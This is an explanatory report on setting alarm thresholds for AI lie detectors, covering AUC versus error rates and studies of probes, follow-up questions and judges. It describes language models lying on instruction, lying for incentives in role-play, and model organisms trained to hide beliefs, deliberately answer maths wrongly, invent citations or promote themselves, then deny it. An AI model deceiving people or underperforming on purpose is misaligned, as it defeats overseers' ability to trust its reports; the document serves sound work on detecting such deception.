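# Choosing Decision Thresholds for AI Lie Detectors When One Threshold Does Not Transfer Across Experiments

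## What a lie detector's score, threshold and AUC tell you

An AI lie detector scores how likely it is that a language model's reply is a lie. The model being checked, called the *subject model*, might be a public chatbot or a system that its developer is auditing before release. To use the scores, someone has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Researchers have built detectors that rank lies above honest replies very well in some experiments, but they have had more trouble finding a threshold that still works when the subject model, the topic or the kind of lie changes.

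In this literature, a lie is a false statement that the subject model itself believes to be false, which distinguishes it from an honest mistake. To tell the two apart, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, give the example of a model trained to claim the sky is green, which is lying only if it still believes otherwise.

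Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, and some researchers think this is a mistake. In a 2026 retrospective on a lie-detection competition, the research group EleutherAI points out that someone who praises the weather in heavy rain knowingly says something false but misleads nobody. The dispute matters for thresholds because every error rate depends on which replies are labelled lies, and those labels are unreliable. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of the labels changed when another model rechecked the study's candidate lies.

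### Four kinds of detector

Pacchiardi and colleagues built a detector that asks *unrelated follow-up questions*. After a reply that may be a lie, it asks the subject model 48 fixed yes/no questions. Some are about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), some are simple questions of fact, and some have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The detector resets the conversation after each question so that one answer cannot influence the next. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of the answers into a probability between 0 and 1, which is the detector's score. This method doesn't require access to the model's inner workings. A later version replaces the yes or no with a measure of how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

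A *probe on the reply* requires access to the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. Cooney and colleagues trained theirs, which they call the Apollo probe, on short statements of fact paired with instructions either to be honest or to deceive. A new reply's score is the probe's average output over the reply's tokens, excluding any reasoning the model wrote before answering.

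The *"did you lie?" probe* also uses activations, but takes them after the researchers ask the subject model whether it lied in its last message. It uses the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no. The probe can still detect a lie that the model denies, because its training examples include models that denied lying after they had lied, as well as models that confessed.

Finally, a *judge* is a second language model that reads the transcript and grades it. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the subject model's reply and written reasoning, asked for a grade from 0 to 10, and treated 8 or more as a lie, a cut-off they chose by rule of thumb. Hopkins and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 100 in one of the prompts they tried.

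These detectors produce scores on different scales. A threshold of 0.8 might be strict for a detector that uses follow-up questions but meaningless for a judge that grades out of 100. Rescaling easily fixes this. It is harder to correct for an unchanged detector that gives systematically higher or lower scores in one *setting* than in another. A setting is one combination of subject model, kind of lie, topic and prompt format.

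### Error rates and the AUC

Two rates describe what a threshold does in a given setting. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of lies that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of honest replies that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so catching more lies generally means more false alarms. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the TPR and the share of honest replies left unflagged. A detector that flags everything, flags nothing or flips a coin scores 0.5.

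Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest replies equal weight, however many of each a test contains. Someone who has to act on alarms also wants to know the *precision*, the share of alarms triggered by lies. Precision depends on the *base rate*, the share of all replies that are lies. When lies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the FPR is low.

The AUC, or AUROC, is the most common summary of a detector and, unlike the figures above, does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves across the whole range of scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 1.0 means every lie scores higher than every honest reply, and 0.5 means the detector ranks them no better than chance.

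The AUC lets researchers compare detectors without first choosing thresholds. Hopkins and colleagues say they reported it instead of accuracy because they wanted to measure ranking alone, and accuracy would have penalised their detectors for a badly placed threshold. That is sensible for testing whether a detector has picked up any signal, but anyone who wants to use the detector still has to choose a threshold.

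Pacchiardi and colleagues listed this problem among the limitations of their own detector. They wrote that one threshold would have worked almost perfectly in many of their experiments, but that others would have needed a different one, and that setting it takes labelled data. A user who moves to a new setting may therefore first need a collection of known lies and known honest replies from that setting. People often want a detector because nobody has such a collection.

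### Why a high AUC is compatible with a useless threshold

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a lie has score *s* and an honest reply has score *h*. If a new setting adds a constant *c* to every score, their order doesn't change, because *s* + *c* > *h* + *c* exactly when *s* > *h*. The AUC therefore stays the same, even though every score has shifted relative to the fixed threshold.

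Suppose a lie detector's scores for honest replies and for lies each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. In setting A, honest replies have a mean score of 0 and lies have a mean of 3. In setting B, all scores are two points higher, so the means are 2 and 5. In both settings, the difference between the scores of a random lie and a random honest reply has mean 3 and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is 0.983 in both settings.

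Now suppose someone has data only from A and puts the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the two means.

| Setting | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| B | 1.5 | 69.1% | 99.98% | 65.4% |
| B | 3.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| A | 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| B | 2.5 | 30.9% | 99.4% | 84.3% |

In B, the threshold of 1.5 catches almost every lie but also flags more than two thirds of the honest replies. Raising the threshold to 3.5 restores the performance the detector had in A. The detector can therefore still tell lies from honest replies as well as it did in A, and retraining it would address the wrong problem.

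If both settings must use the same threshold, 2.5 gives the highest average balanced accuracy, but the figure falls to 84% in each. At that threshold, the detector misses about three in ten lies in A and wrongly flags about three in ten honest replies in B. Whether that is tolerable depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

Real detectors can also rank replies well but classify them poorly. In the competition that EleutherAI describes, one probe on the reply reached an AUC of 0.950 on lies from a Qwen model in one test set, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.635. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, as in the example, a well-placed threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.88. A reader who saw only the AUC would have badly overestimated how accurate the probe's decisions were. A uniform shift in the scores may have caused the gap, but the scores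 could also have spread out or changed shape.

### What pooling the settings adds

Pooling the replies from both settings and computing a single AUC reveals part of the problem, because the pooled AUC also compares lies from one setting with honest replies from the other.

The arithmetic comes from research on fairness, where the groups are usually groups of people. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in clinical machine learning, writes the overall AUC as a weighted sum of four terms, two within groups and two across them. For the example here:

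pooled AUC = *a*·*h*·(0.983) + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *h*)·(0.983) + *a*·(1 − *h*)·(0.760) + (1 − *a*)·*h*·(0.9998)

where *a* is the share of all lies that come from setting A and *h* is the share of all honest replies that come from setting A. The 0.760 is the chance that a lie from A, with mean 3, outranks an honest reply from B, with mean 2. The 0.9998 is the chance that a lie from B outranks an honest reply from A. If each setting supplies half the lies and half the honest replies, every term has a weight of one quarter and the pooled AUC is about 0.93.

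The fall in AUC from 0.983 to 0.93 is only a mild warning of a threshold that flags 69% of honest replies in one of the two settings. The pooled AUC also depends on what share of the lies and of the honest replies comes from each setting. If 90% of the lies come from A and 90% of the honest replies come from B, the pooled AUC drops to 0.80. If those proportions are reversed, it rises to 0.99, which is higher than in either setting separately, even though the score distributions within each setting are exactly the same as before.

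Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, found this distortion when measuring bias in classifiers that flag toxic online comments. They calculated pinned AUC by pooling comments about one identity group with comments drawn from the whole test set. For one classifier and the word "gay", it was 0.87. When they deleted half of the non-toxic comments containing the word, it rose to 0.91, although the classifier and its bias had not changed.

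Reporting the cross-group terms separately is more informative. The companion paper *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) does this for toxicity scores, and the same method applies directly to lie detector scores. In the running example, the figure of 0.760 for lies from A against honest replies from B shows that honest replies in B get scores fairly similar to those of lies in A, so a threshold suited to A will produce false alarms in B.

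Even this check can miss a threshold that fails. If the shift between the settings is still two points but lies score ten points above honest replies instead of three, all four terms are 1.000 to three decimal places, and a threshold near 6 would make almost no errors in either setting. But a user who has only honest replies from A cannot identify that threshold. If this user sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of honest replies in A exceed, the FPR in B will be 37%. The direct test is to apply the chosen threshold in each setting and count the errors.

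### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on lie detection use "calibration" in two senses. One is setting a threshold from data, as when Cooney and colleagues calibrate a threshold by choosing the score that 1% of replies exceed on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The examples used to set the threshold are called a *calibration set*, and are separate from those used to train or test the detector.

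In statistics, "calibrated" more often describes the scores themselves. A detector has calibrated probabilities if, among the replies it scores at 0.8, about 80% are lies. Hopkins and colleagues use this sense when they worry about poorly calibrated probabilities. Calibrated scores would make thresholds much easier to choose, since a user could decide how probable a lie must be before it is worth investigating and use that probability as the threshold.

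Pacchiardi and colleagues' detector is a logistic regression that outputs a probability. They fitted it to equal numbers of lies and honest replies from one subject model, GPT-3.5, so its probabilities refer to similar replies in that proportion. A threshold of 0.5 may therefore not suit other replies or other proportions of lies.

Converting scores into probabilities does not remove the shift between settings either. In the running example, if lies make up half the replies in each setting, a reply that scores 1.5 has a 50% chance of being a lie in A but about a 1 in 400 chance in B. A conversion fitted on A would give 50% in both settings.

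## What happened when thresholds were carried to new experiments

Researchers have seldom tested directly whether a lie detector's threshold still works in a new setting. Most papers report AUCs, which don't depend on any one threshold. The most useful evidence comes from the 2023 paper that introduced the detector based on unrelated follow-up questions, a 2024 re-analysis of its code, and a larger study published in June 2026 by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

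### High AUCs from a frozen detector

Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their detector on one kind of lie. They told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to answer questions either falsely or truthfully, and collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest replies. They fitted the logistic regression to 70% of these and kept its weights fixed in every later experiment. Each of those experiments changed the topic, the way they got the model to lie, or the model itself.

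| What differed from training | AUC |
|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | above 0.99 |
| Instructions to lie left out of training | 0.99 |
| Lies about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Lies that serve a goal, in role-play | 0.76 |
| Wrong answers that agree with the user's suggestion | 0.42 |
| Wrong answers that follow a pattern in the examples | 0.69 |
| GPT-3, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
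| Alpaca-7B, told to lie | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.80 |
| LLaMA-30B, four versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions fine-tuned to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |

The role-play experiment used 52 scenarios that gave GPT-3.5 a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, it played a pet-shop salesperson who had to sell an unhealthy breed of dog. The honest replies came from a version of each scenario without the incentive. These lies are closer to what a monitor would look for than lies told on instruction, but the detector was much worse at ranking them above honest replies. It scored a random honest reply higher than a random lie about one time in four.

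In the two experiments with AUCs below 0.5, the detector tended to give honest replies higher scores than lies, so changing the threshold would not have fixed it. One of these experiments tested a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B and had an AUC of 0.46. The other four versions differed from it only in their fine-tuning, but had AUCs of 0.87 or more. The second experiment, on replies that agreed with the user, had an AUC of 0.42, which rose to 0.74 with the detector variant that measures how strongly the model favours yes or no. This variant ranked replies better in nearly all the experiments, and later studies have generally used it.

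The remaining AUCs are good, but they don't show that a threshold transfers, because Pacchiardi and colleagues computed them separately for each experiment. They did not report error rates at a fixed threshold alongside these AUCs, or specify which experiments would have needed a different threshold and how different it would have been.

This is a serious gap for the main use Pacchiardi and colleagues had in mind, which was to help people who are talking to a model controlled by someone else, perhaps a scammer. These people may not know which model it is, and they would struggle to collect the labelled lies needed to set a threshold.

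### Different models needed different thresholds

Karolina Dabkowska looked into this in 2024, in a four-week project for an AI alignment course. Using the released code, Dabkowska examined the detector's scores for GPT-3.5, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, and added GPT-4o, which OpenAI released after the original paper. The AUCs were good for all four models. Dabkowska then computed accuracy, precision and recall (another name for the TPR) at the software's default threshold of 0.5. Those figures were worrying, so Dabkowska looked more closely at the scores.

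The distribution of scores differed greatly between models, so the best threshold differed too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had fairly similar distributions, but those of Alpaca and Vicuna were so different that Dabkowska considered their answers effectively unlike anything in the detector's training data. The scores for lies and honest replies also overlapped more for these two models, which fits their lower AUCs in the original paper. So for Alpaca and Vicuna, the detector ranked replies less well and the threshold was also in the wrong place.

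Dabkowska concluded that nobody could rely on the detector without knowing which model it was checking. For a known model, though, a user would not need to retrain the detector and could instead collect some labelled replies and look for a better threshold. The GPT-4o result is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a threshold might carry over from one OpenAI model to a later one even if it fails on small open models, but four models are too few to establish that pattern.

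The test sets were small, with a few hundred examples for each model. They included a question only if the model could answer it correctly, lied about it when told to, and stood by the lie more than 80% of the time when challenged. Each model therefore had a different set of questions, and Dabkowska gave GPT-4o only half of the original pool to save money. Some of the difference between models may be due to the questions.

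The best thresholds also deserve less weight than the errors at 0.5. Dabkowska chose and tested them on the same labelled replies, so they look better than they would on new replies. When the scores of lies and honest replies are far apart, any threshold in a wide range makes almost no errors. Two models can then have very different "best" thresholds even though a single value between them would work for both. Errors at a threshold fixed in advance don't have this problem.

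Another weakness of the original study and the re-analysis is that neither shows what share of honest replies would raise an alarm when the model has not been told to be truthful or consistent. To get honest replies, Pacchiardi and colleagues told the models to tell the truth, and some of their prompts also asked for consistency in later answers. Dabkowska objected that ordinary users don't talk to chatbots like this. The detector's scores are based on the model's later answers, so an instruction about those answers could easily change the scores.

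### Thresholds set on ordinary instructions

Cooney and colleagues, the researchers at the Institute, did start from ordinary replies. For the reply probe, the did-you-lie probe and the unrelated-questions detector, they set the threshold at the score that 1% of replies to the Alpaca instructions exceeded. Alpaca-7B, the model in the earlier studies, was trained on the same collection. Dabkowska's threshold had to carry over from one model to another. Cooney and colleagues trained these detectors afresh for each subject model, so their threshold only had to carry over from everyday requests to situations in which the model might lie.

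They first tried this on prompted lies. They gave 31 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) trivia questions with one of 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying. The lying prompts used pressure, role-play or direct instructions, and half also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The test had about 5,000 samples and included only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

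The same rule for setting thresholds gave uneven results. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 for the reply probe, from 0.68 to 0.93 for the did-you-lie probe and from 0.74 to 0.94 for the unrelated questions. It tended to be higher on more capable models. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the reply probe reached 0.95 but the did-you-lie probe only 0.68. The study's results for individual models include balanced accuracy but not AUC, so it is unclear whether the did-you-lie probe ranked Gemma's replies badly or just had a poor threshold.

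The judge used the same cut-off, 8 out of 10, for every model. Its balanced accuracy was 0.97 or more on several recent models but between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models. These older models write no separate reasoning before they answer, so the judge has much less information to use. Its low accuracy on them does not necessarily mean that 8 was the wrong cut-off.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the detectors on 13 *model organisms*, models that researchers train to show a particular behaviour so that they can test detectors on it. They trained theirs from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, using seven hidden behaviours. One organism believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. Others invent citations or subtly promote themselves. Each organism mentions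 the behaviour in its written reasoning but denies it in its reply.

The researchers asked these models about their hidden behaviour and also asked control questions about behaviours they didn't have. For example, a model that hides its belief about the user's gender might be asked whether it knows the user's hair colour. Its "no" is honest, but it resembles the lies far more than it resembles a reply to an everyday Alpaca request. So a threshold that 1% of Alpaca replies exceed may not give a 1% false positive rate on honest denials.

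The first two columns below are the medians that Cooney and colleagues report. The last two were calculated for this report and show the balanced accuracy that each AUC would allow if the scores of lies and honest replies followed two bell curves of equal width.

| Detector and test | AUC | Balanced accuracy | Calculated: best threshold | Calculated: FPR of exactly 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply probe, prompted lies | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
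| Reply probe, model organisms | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Did-you-lie probe, prompted lies | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Did-you-lie probe, model organisms | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated questions, prompted lies | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Unrelated questions, model organisms | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

All three detectors did much worse on the model organisms, but how much worse is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues describe the drop as relative to prompted lies on the same models, but their separate results for the two original Qwen models give different baselines. On those two models, the reply probe scored 0.95 and 0.84, the did-you-lie probe 0.93 and 0.88, and the unrelated questions 0.76 and 0.80. Measured from these baselines, the did-you-lie probe dropped more than the medians suggest and the unrelated questions dropped less.

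The judge did best on the organisms, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only replies in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. They acknowledge that this favoured the judge.

### What a balanced accuracy of 0.52 can mean

It is tempting to read the reply probe's 0.52 as a threshold that failed to transfer. The calculation shows why that doesn't follow. Let *d* be the distance between the mean score of lies and the mean score of honest replies, measured in standard deviations, and let Φ(*x*) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. Then:

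- AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)
- balanced accuracy at the best threshold = Φ(*d*/2)
- TPR when the FPR is exactly 1% = 1 − Φ(2.33 − *d*)

An AUC of 0.75 means that the average scores for lies and honest statements are 0.95 standard deviations apart (*d* = 0.95). The best threshold is halfway between the two means and gives a balanced accuracy of 0.68. A threshold with an FPR of 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean. Only 8.5% of lies score above it, so balanced accuracy falls to (0.085 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.54.

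That is close to the reported 0.52, so the result may not involve a threshold shift. The probe ranked the organisms' replies less well than it ranked prompted lies, and under a strict target it caught about one lie in twelve. Detectors often rank unfamiliar lies less well. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned detectors that reached an AUC of 0.95 on kinds of lie included in training but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

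However, a threshold that moved a long way could also produce a balanced accuracy of 0.52. With the same AUC, the probe would have that balanced accuracy if it flagged 0.4% of honest replies and 4% of lies, or if all the scores had risen so far that it flagged 96% of honest replies and nearly every lie. Anyone using the detector would notice the difference immediately, but balanced accuracy is the same in both cases.

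The realised FPR, meaning the share of the organisms' honest replies that actually raised an alarm, would distinguish these cases. Cooney and colleagues chart the TPR for each group of organisms but don't report the FPR. A reader can work it out from the other two figures:

FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × balanced accuracy

If balanced accuracy is 0.52, a TPR of 5% means an FPR of 1%, and a TPR of 90% means an FPR of 86%. Values read off a chart can distinguish these two cases but can't confirm that a threshold met a 1% FPR target, because an error of one percentage point in balanced accuracy changes the calculated FPR by two points. The test is also small for this purpose. The set of questions about the user's gender has 80 controls, so if the model answers each one once, a single false alarm means an FPR of 1.25%.

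The did-you-lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the organisms is harder to explain by a strict target alone. Its median AUC there is the same as the reply probe's, and under the bell-curve assumption, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would require an FPR of at least 13%, which is far above the target. But a minority of lies may have scored far above everything else. The probe could then have reached 0.65 by catching 31% of lies at an FPR of 1%, and a monitor with that performance could be useful.

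Cooney and colleagues conclude that the did-you-lie probe retained more signal than the reply probe or the unrelated questions. Its median balanced accuracy is the highest of the three, but its median AUC is the same as the reply probe's. Its advantage over the reply probe therefore appears only when a threshold is applied, and may partly reflect where the 1% rule happened to put each threshold.

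On prompted lies, the reported balanced accuracies equal or slightly exceed the highest that any threshold could achieve if the scores followed bell curves, which is a reason not to take the bell curves too literally. Either the scores had another shape, or the median AUC and the median balanced accuracy came from different models. If the reply probe's FPR stayed at 1%, its balanced accuracy of 0.85 means that it caught 71% of the lies. If the FPR rose, the threshold missed its target, but the rise may have improved balanced accuracy, which gives TPR and FPR equal weight. That improvement would not help a user with good reasons for a 1% limit.

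Another experiment helps separate the effect of training from that of the behaviour itself. Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to tell an ordinary Qwen model to hide that it knew the user's gender. The reply probe again had a balanced accuracy of about 0.5, with an AUC of 0.68, and the unrelated questions did about as badly. These detectors evidently work poorly on this kind of denial whether or not anyone has trained it into the model. The did-you-lie probe, which had problems when the researchers trained the behaviour in, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 here and an AUC between 0.90 and 0.93. Under the bell-curve assumption, that balanced accuracy is about the best any threshold could give at that AUC. A threshold from everyday instructions therefore seems to have carried over to quite different replies with little loss of balanced accuracy.

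### Evidence from newer tests

Some results from the lie-detection competition that EleutherAI entered in July 2026 are hard to explain by a strict 1% target. On the same test set and Qwen model as the example in the previous section, the organisers' did-you-lie probe had an AUC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. Another of their probes, which also used a follow-up question, had an AUC of 0.989 but a balanced accuracy of 0.818. On a Gemma model, using the unrelated questions gave an AUC of 0.786 but a balanced accuracy of 0.502.

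If the scores for honest and deceptive replies had followed bell curves of equal width, holding the FPR at 1% would have given balanced accuracies of about 0.60, 0.90 and 0.55 respectively. All three detectors did worse. Where balanced accuracy was 0.500, almost all replies, or almost none, probably crossed the threshold. This is stronger evidence of misplaced thresholds than the Institute's medians, but EleutherAI doesn't say how the organisers set the thresholds, which could have been poor choices from the start. After three weeks the competition switched from ranking entries by balanced accuracy to ranking them by AUC, so choosing a good threshold no longer improved a team's place on the leaderboard.

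In October, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) got a more encouraging result when they retested the Institute's model organisms with more powerful probes. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts, mostly ones where the conversation itself shows whether a statement is false. Their strongest design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers of the subject model, whereas each of the Institute's probes used a single layer.

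Hollinsworth and colleagues also used the Institute's chart to estimate the did-you-lie probe's AUCs at about 0.83 for the organisms that hide the user's gender and 0.74 for both the maths organisms and the remaining group. Their own probes ranked replies better in two of the three groups.

In one comparison, two organisms both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one is lying. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe had an AUC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies with an FPR of 3%, using what Hollinsworth and colleagues call in-distribution thresholds. That most naturally means thresholds set on data like the probe's training data, in which case they carried over well to a new kind of lie. The balanced accuracy of 0.955 is close to the 0.966 that the best threshold would give under the bell-curve assumption. But this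 is a single pair of organisms, and an FPR of 3% would be three times too high for someone who had promised 1%.

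## Finding out why the scores moved

When a threshold starts to produce too many false alarms, or misses lies it used to catch, choosing a new one works well only if the detector still ranks lies above honest replies in the new setting. Otherwise a new threshold mostly trades one kind of error for the other, and the user may need a different detector. A few checks can show which problem the user has, although the most informative ones need labelled lies.

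### Rule out a scoring mistake or a strict target

Sometimes scores move only because someone computed them differently. Cooney and colleagues took their reply probe from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and they found a mistake of this kind when they replicated that study. It had reported a TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. Each reply's score was the average of its token scores, but the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration replies. When Cooney and colleagues averaged each reply's token scores before setting the threshold, the TPR fell to 73.2%.

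The threshold was too low, which is slightly surprising because averages vary less than individual tokens, so a threshold taken from tokens should usually be too high. One possible reason is that long replies contribute most of the tokens in the pool. A short honest reply with a high score adds only a few tokens but still counts as a whole false alarm.

Similar mismatches can arise if the probe reads a different layer for the new replies than for the calibration replies, or if the average includes the model's written reasoning for only one of the two sets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on eight datasets from the competition that EleutherAI entered. Its mean AUC was 0.657 without the reasoning tokens and 0.758 with them.

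A strict FPR target can also produce a low TPR without any shift, as may have happened with the model organisms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes a probe for falsified claims with an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set at an FPR of 2% on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1% in the same setting, it caught only 18.9%, so more than a third of the deceptive runs scored between the two thresholds. Before attributing a TPR of 19% in a new setting to a shift, evaluators should therefore check what TPR the same FPR target gave in the old one.

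### Four ways the scores can move

The most benign possibility is that all the scores shift or stretch together, so that the new distributions are what you would get by applying the same increasing function *g* to every old score, for lies and honest replies alike. The two-point difference between settings A and B was an example, with *g*(*s*) = *s* + 2. In any such case, the AUC stays the same, and moving the threshold from *t* to *g*(*t*) restores both error rates. Keeping the old threshold has the same effect as choosing a different threshold in the old setting, so the TPR and the FPR both rise or both fall.

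Alternatively, only the scores for honest replies may move, perhaps because the new topic raises them. Or only the scores for lies may move, perhaps because the subject model now lies in a way that was missing from the detector's training data. Either change alters the gap between the two sets of scores, and so changes the AUC. If the gap narrows, a new threshold can recover some of the lost performance, but not all of it.

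Finally, the detector may stop ranking lies above honest replies at all, or may rank them the wrong way round. No threshold helps then.

The table below starts from setting A, where scores average 0 for honest replies and 3 for lies, and the threshold is 1.5. In the last two columns, "Honest, new v. old" is the chance that a random honest reply from the new setting scores higher than one from the old setting, and "Lies, new v. old" is the same for lies. A value of 0.50 means the scores did not move overall.

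| What changed | FPR | TPR | AUC in new setting | Honest, new v. old | Lies, new v. old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.983 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All scores rise by 2 | 69.1% | 99.98% | 0.983 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All scores double | 22.7% | 98.8% | 0.983 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Honest replies rise by 1.5 | 50.0% | 93.3% | 0.856 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Lies fall by 1.5 | 6.7% | 50.0% | 0.856 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
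| Lies fall by 3 (order lost) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Honest replies rise by 1.5, lies fall by 3 (order reversed) | 50.0% | 6.7% | 0.144 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

AUC is the same whether honest scores rise by 1.5 or lie scores fall by 1.5. Balanced accuracy is also the same, at 72%, and the best new threshold would raise it to only 77%. But with the old threshold, the detector flags half of all honest replies as lies in the first case and misses half the lies in the second.

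Comparing old and new honest replies with a single number can miss a change in how spread out the scores are. In the row where all scores double, the number is still 0.50 because the centre of the honest scores hasn't moved, but the FPR has more than tripled because the scores have spread out. Comparing high percentiles, such as the 95th and the 99th, would reveal this.

### Which checks need labels

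Without any labels, a user can plot all the new scores and count the alarms. The share of replies that raise an alarm is

alarm rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

When lies are rare, the alarm rate is close to the FPR. A jump in the alarm rate from 7% to 50% suggests that the scores of honest replies have shifted, unless the model has started lying far more often. But a fall in the scores of lies can go unnoticed. If 1% of replies are lies, the 1.5-point drop in the table only changes the alarm rate from 7.5% to 7.1%, even though the detector now misses half the lies.

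Replies that the user knows to be honest allow a better check, because the user can compare their scores directly with those of the old honest replies. But if these scores have changed, the user still can't tell whether the scores of lies have changed too. Suppose honest replies' scores have risen by 1.5 points and the user raises the threshold by the same amount, to 3. The FPR returns to 6.7%. The TPR returns to 93.3% if the scores of lies also rose by 1.5 points, but falls to 50% if they didn't change.

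Settling the question takes labelled lies from the new setting as well. Two plots are then useful:

- **TPR against FPR.** Draw the curve for each setting and mark the point that the old threshold gives. If all the scores moved together, the two curves coincide and only the mark moves. Otherwise the curve itself has changed.
- **New percentiles against old ones.** Plot each percentile of the new honest scores against the same percentile of the old honest scores, then do the same for lies. If both sets of points fall on one rising curve, all the scores moved together, and that curve is the function *g*. A straight line parallel to the diagonal means a shift, and a line with a different slope means a stretch. Two separate curves mean that lies and honest replies moved differently.

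Small samples can make these plots misleading. In one comparison, Al Zami and colleagues had only 34 lies from a Gemma model, which they considered too few to tell whether their detector worked.

### Probes used on text from a different source

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, measured the effect of training a probe on text that differs from the text it has to check. This study is separate from the October one with the axial probe. The researchers used the probe to help train language models. Replies it flagged went to an expensive, reliable reviewer, and the rest went to a cheap one that lies could fool. Too many false alarms would wipe out the savings.

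Most of the text Hollinsworth and colleagues used came from DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 queries, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. They also trained probes on two other datasets and tested them on DolusChat. MASK has 1,000 examples of true and false statements in situations with varying pressure to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts has 612 simple statements of fact. The FPRs below are the ones they report at a TPR of 90%. The last column shows the AUC calculated from each pair of rates, assuming the scores follow two bell curves of equal width.

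| Subject model | Probe's training data | FPR at 90% TPR | Calculated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 0.998 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 0.985 |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 0.95 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 0.99 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% | 0.85 to 0.72 |

Training the Llama probe on MASK instead of DolusChat multiplied its false alarms by twelve, although its AUC barely changed. The same change made the Qwen probe impractical.

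For these figures, the researchers chose thresholds that caught between 60% and 99% of the lies in the new text and recorded the FPR at each. With the TPR fixed, any weakness in the probe has to appear as extra false alarms. If all the scores had shifted equally, the threshold would have moved with them and the FPR would not have changed. The high FPRs for Qwen therefore show that the scores of lies and honest replies overlap on DolusChat. No other threshold would let the same probe catch 90% of the lies with fewer false alarms. The results don't show how a threshold set on MASK and left unchanged would have performed on DolusChat, since all the scores may also have shifted.

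The same study compared *on-policy* text, which the subject model wrote itself, with *off-policy* text, which came from people or other models. Probes trained on off-policy text classified on-policy replies poorly. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they flagged more than half of the truthful replies at high TPRs, and their AUC also fell. The opposite mismatch also raised the FPR, especially for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the training text and the new text were both on-policy, the FPR for the larger model stayed low up to a TPR of 90%.

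Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the off-policy replies were easier to classify because they were shorter and followed instructions better. Length could also have been a cue in the on-policy data, where the 8B model's deceptive replies averaged 222 tokens and its truthful ones 274. Another possible explanation is that the on-policy labels were worse. They came from a language-model judge, whose mistakes would make any detector look less accurate.

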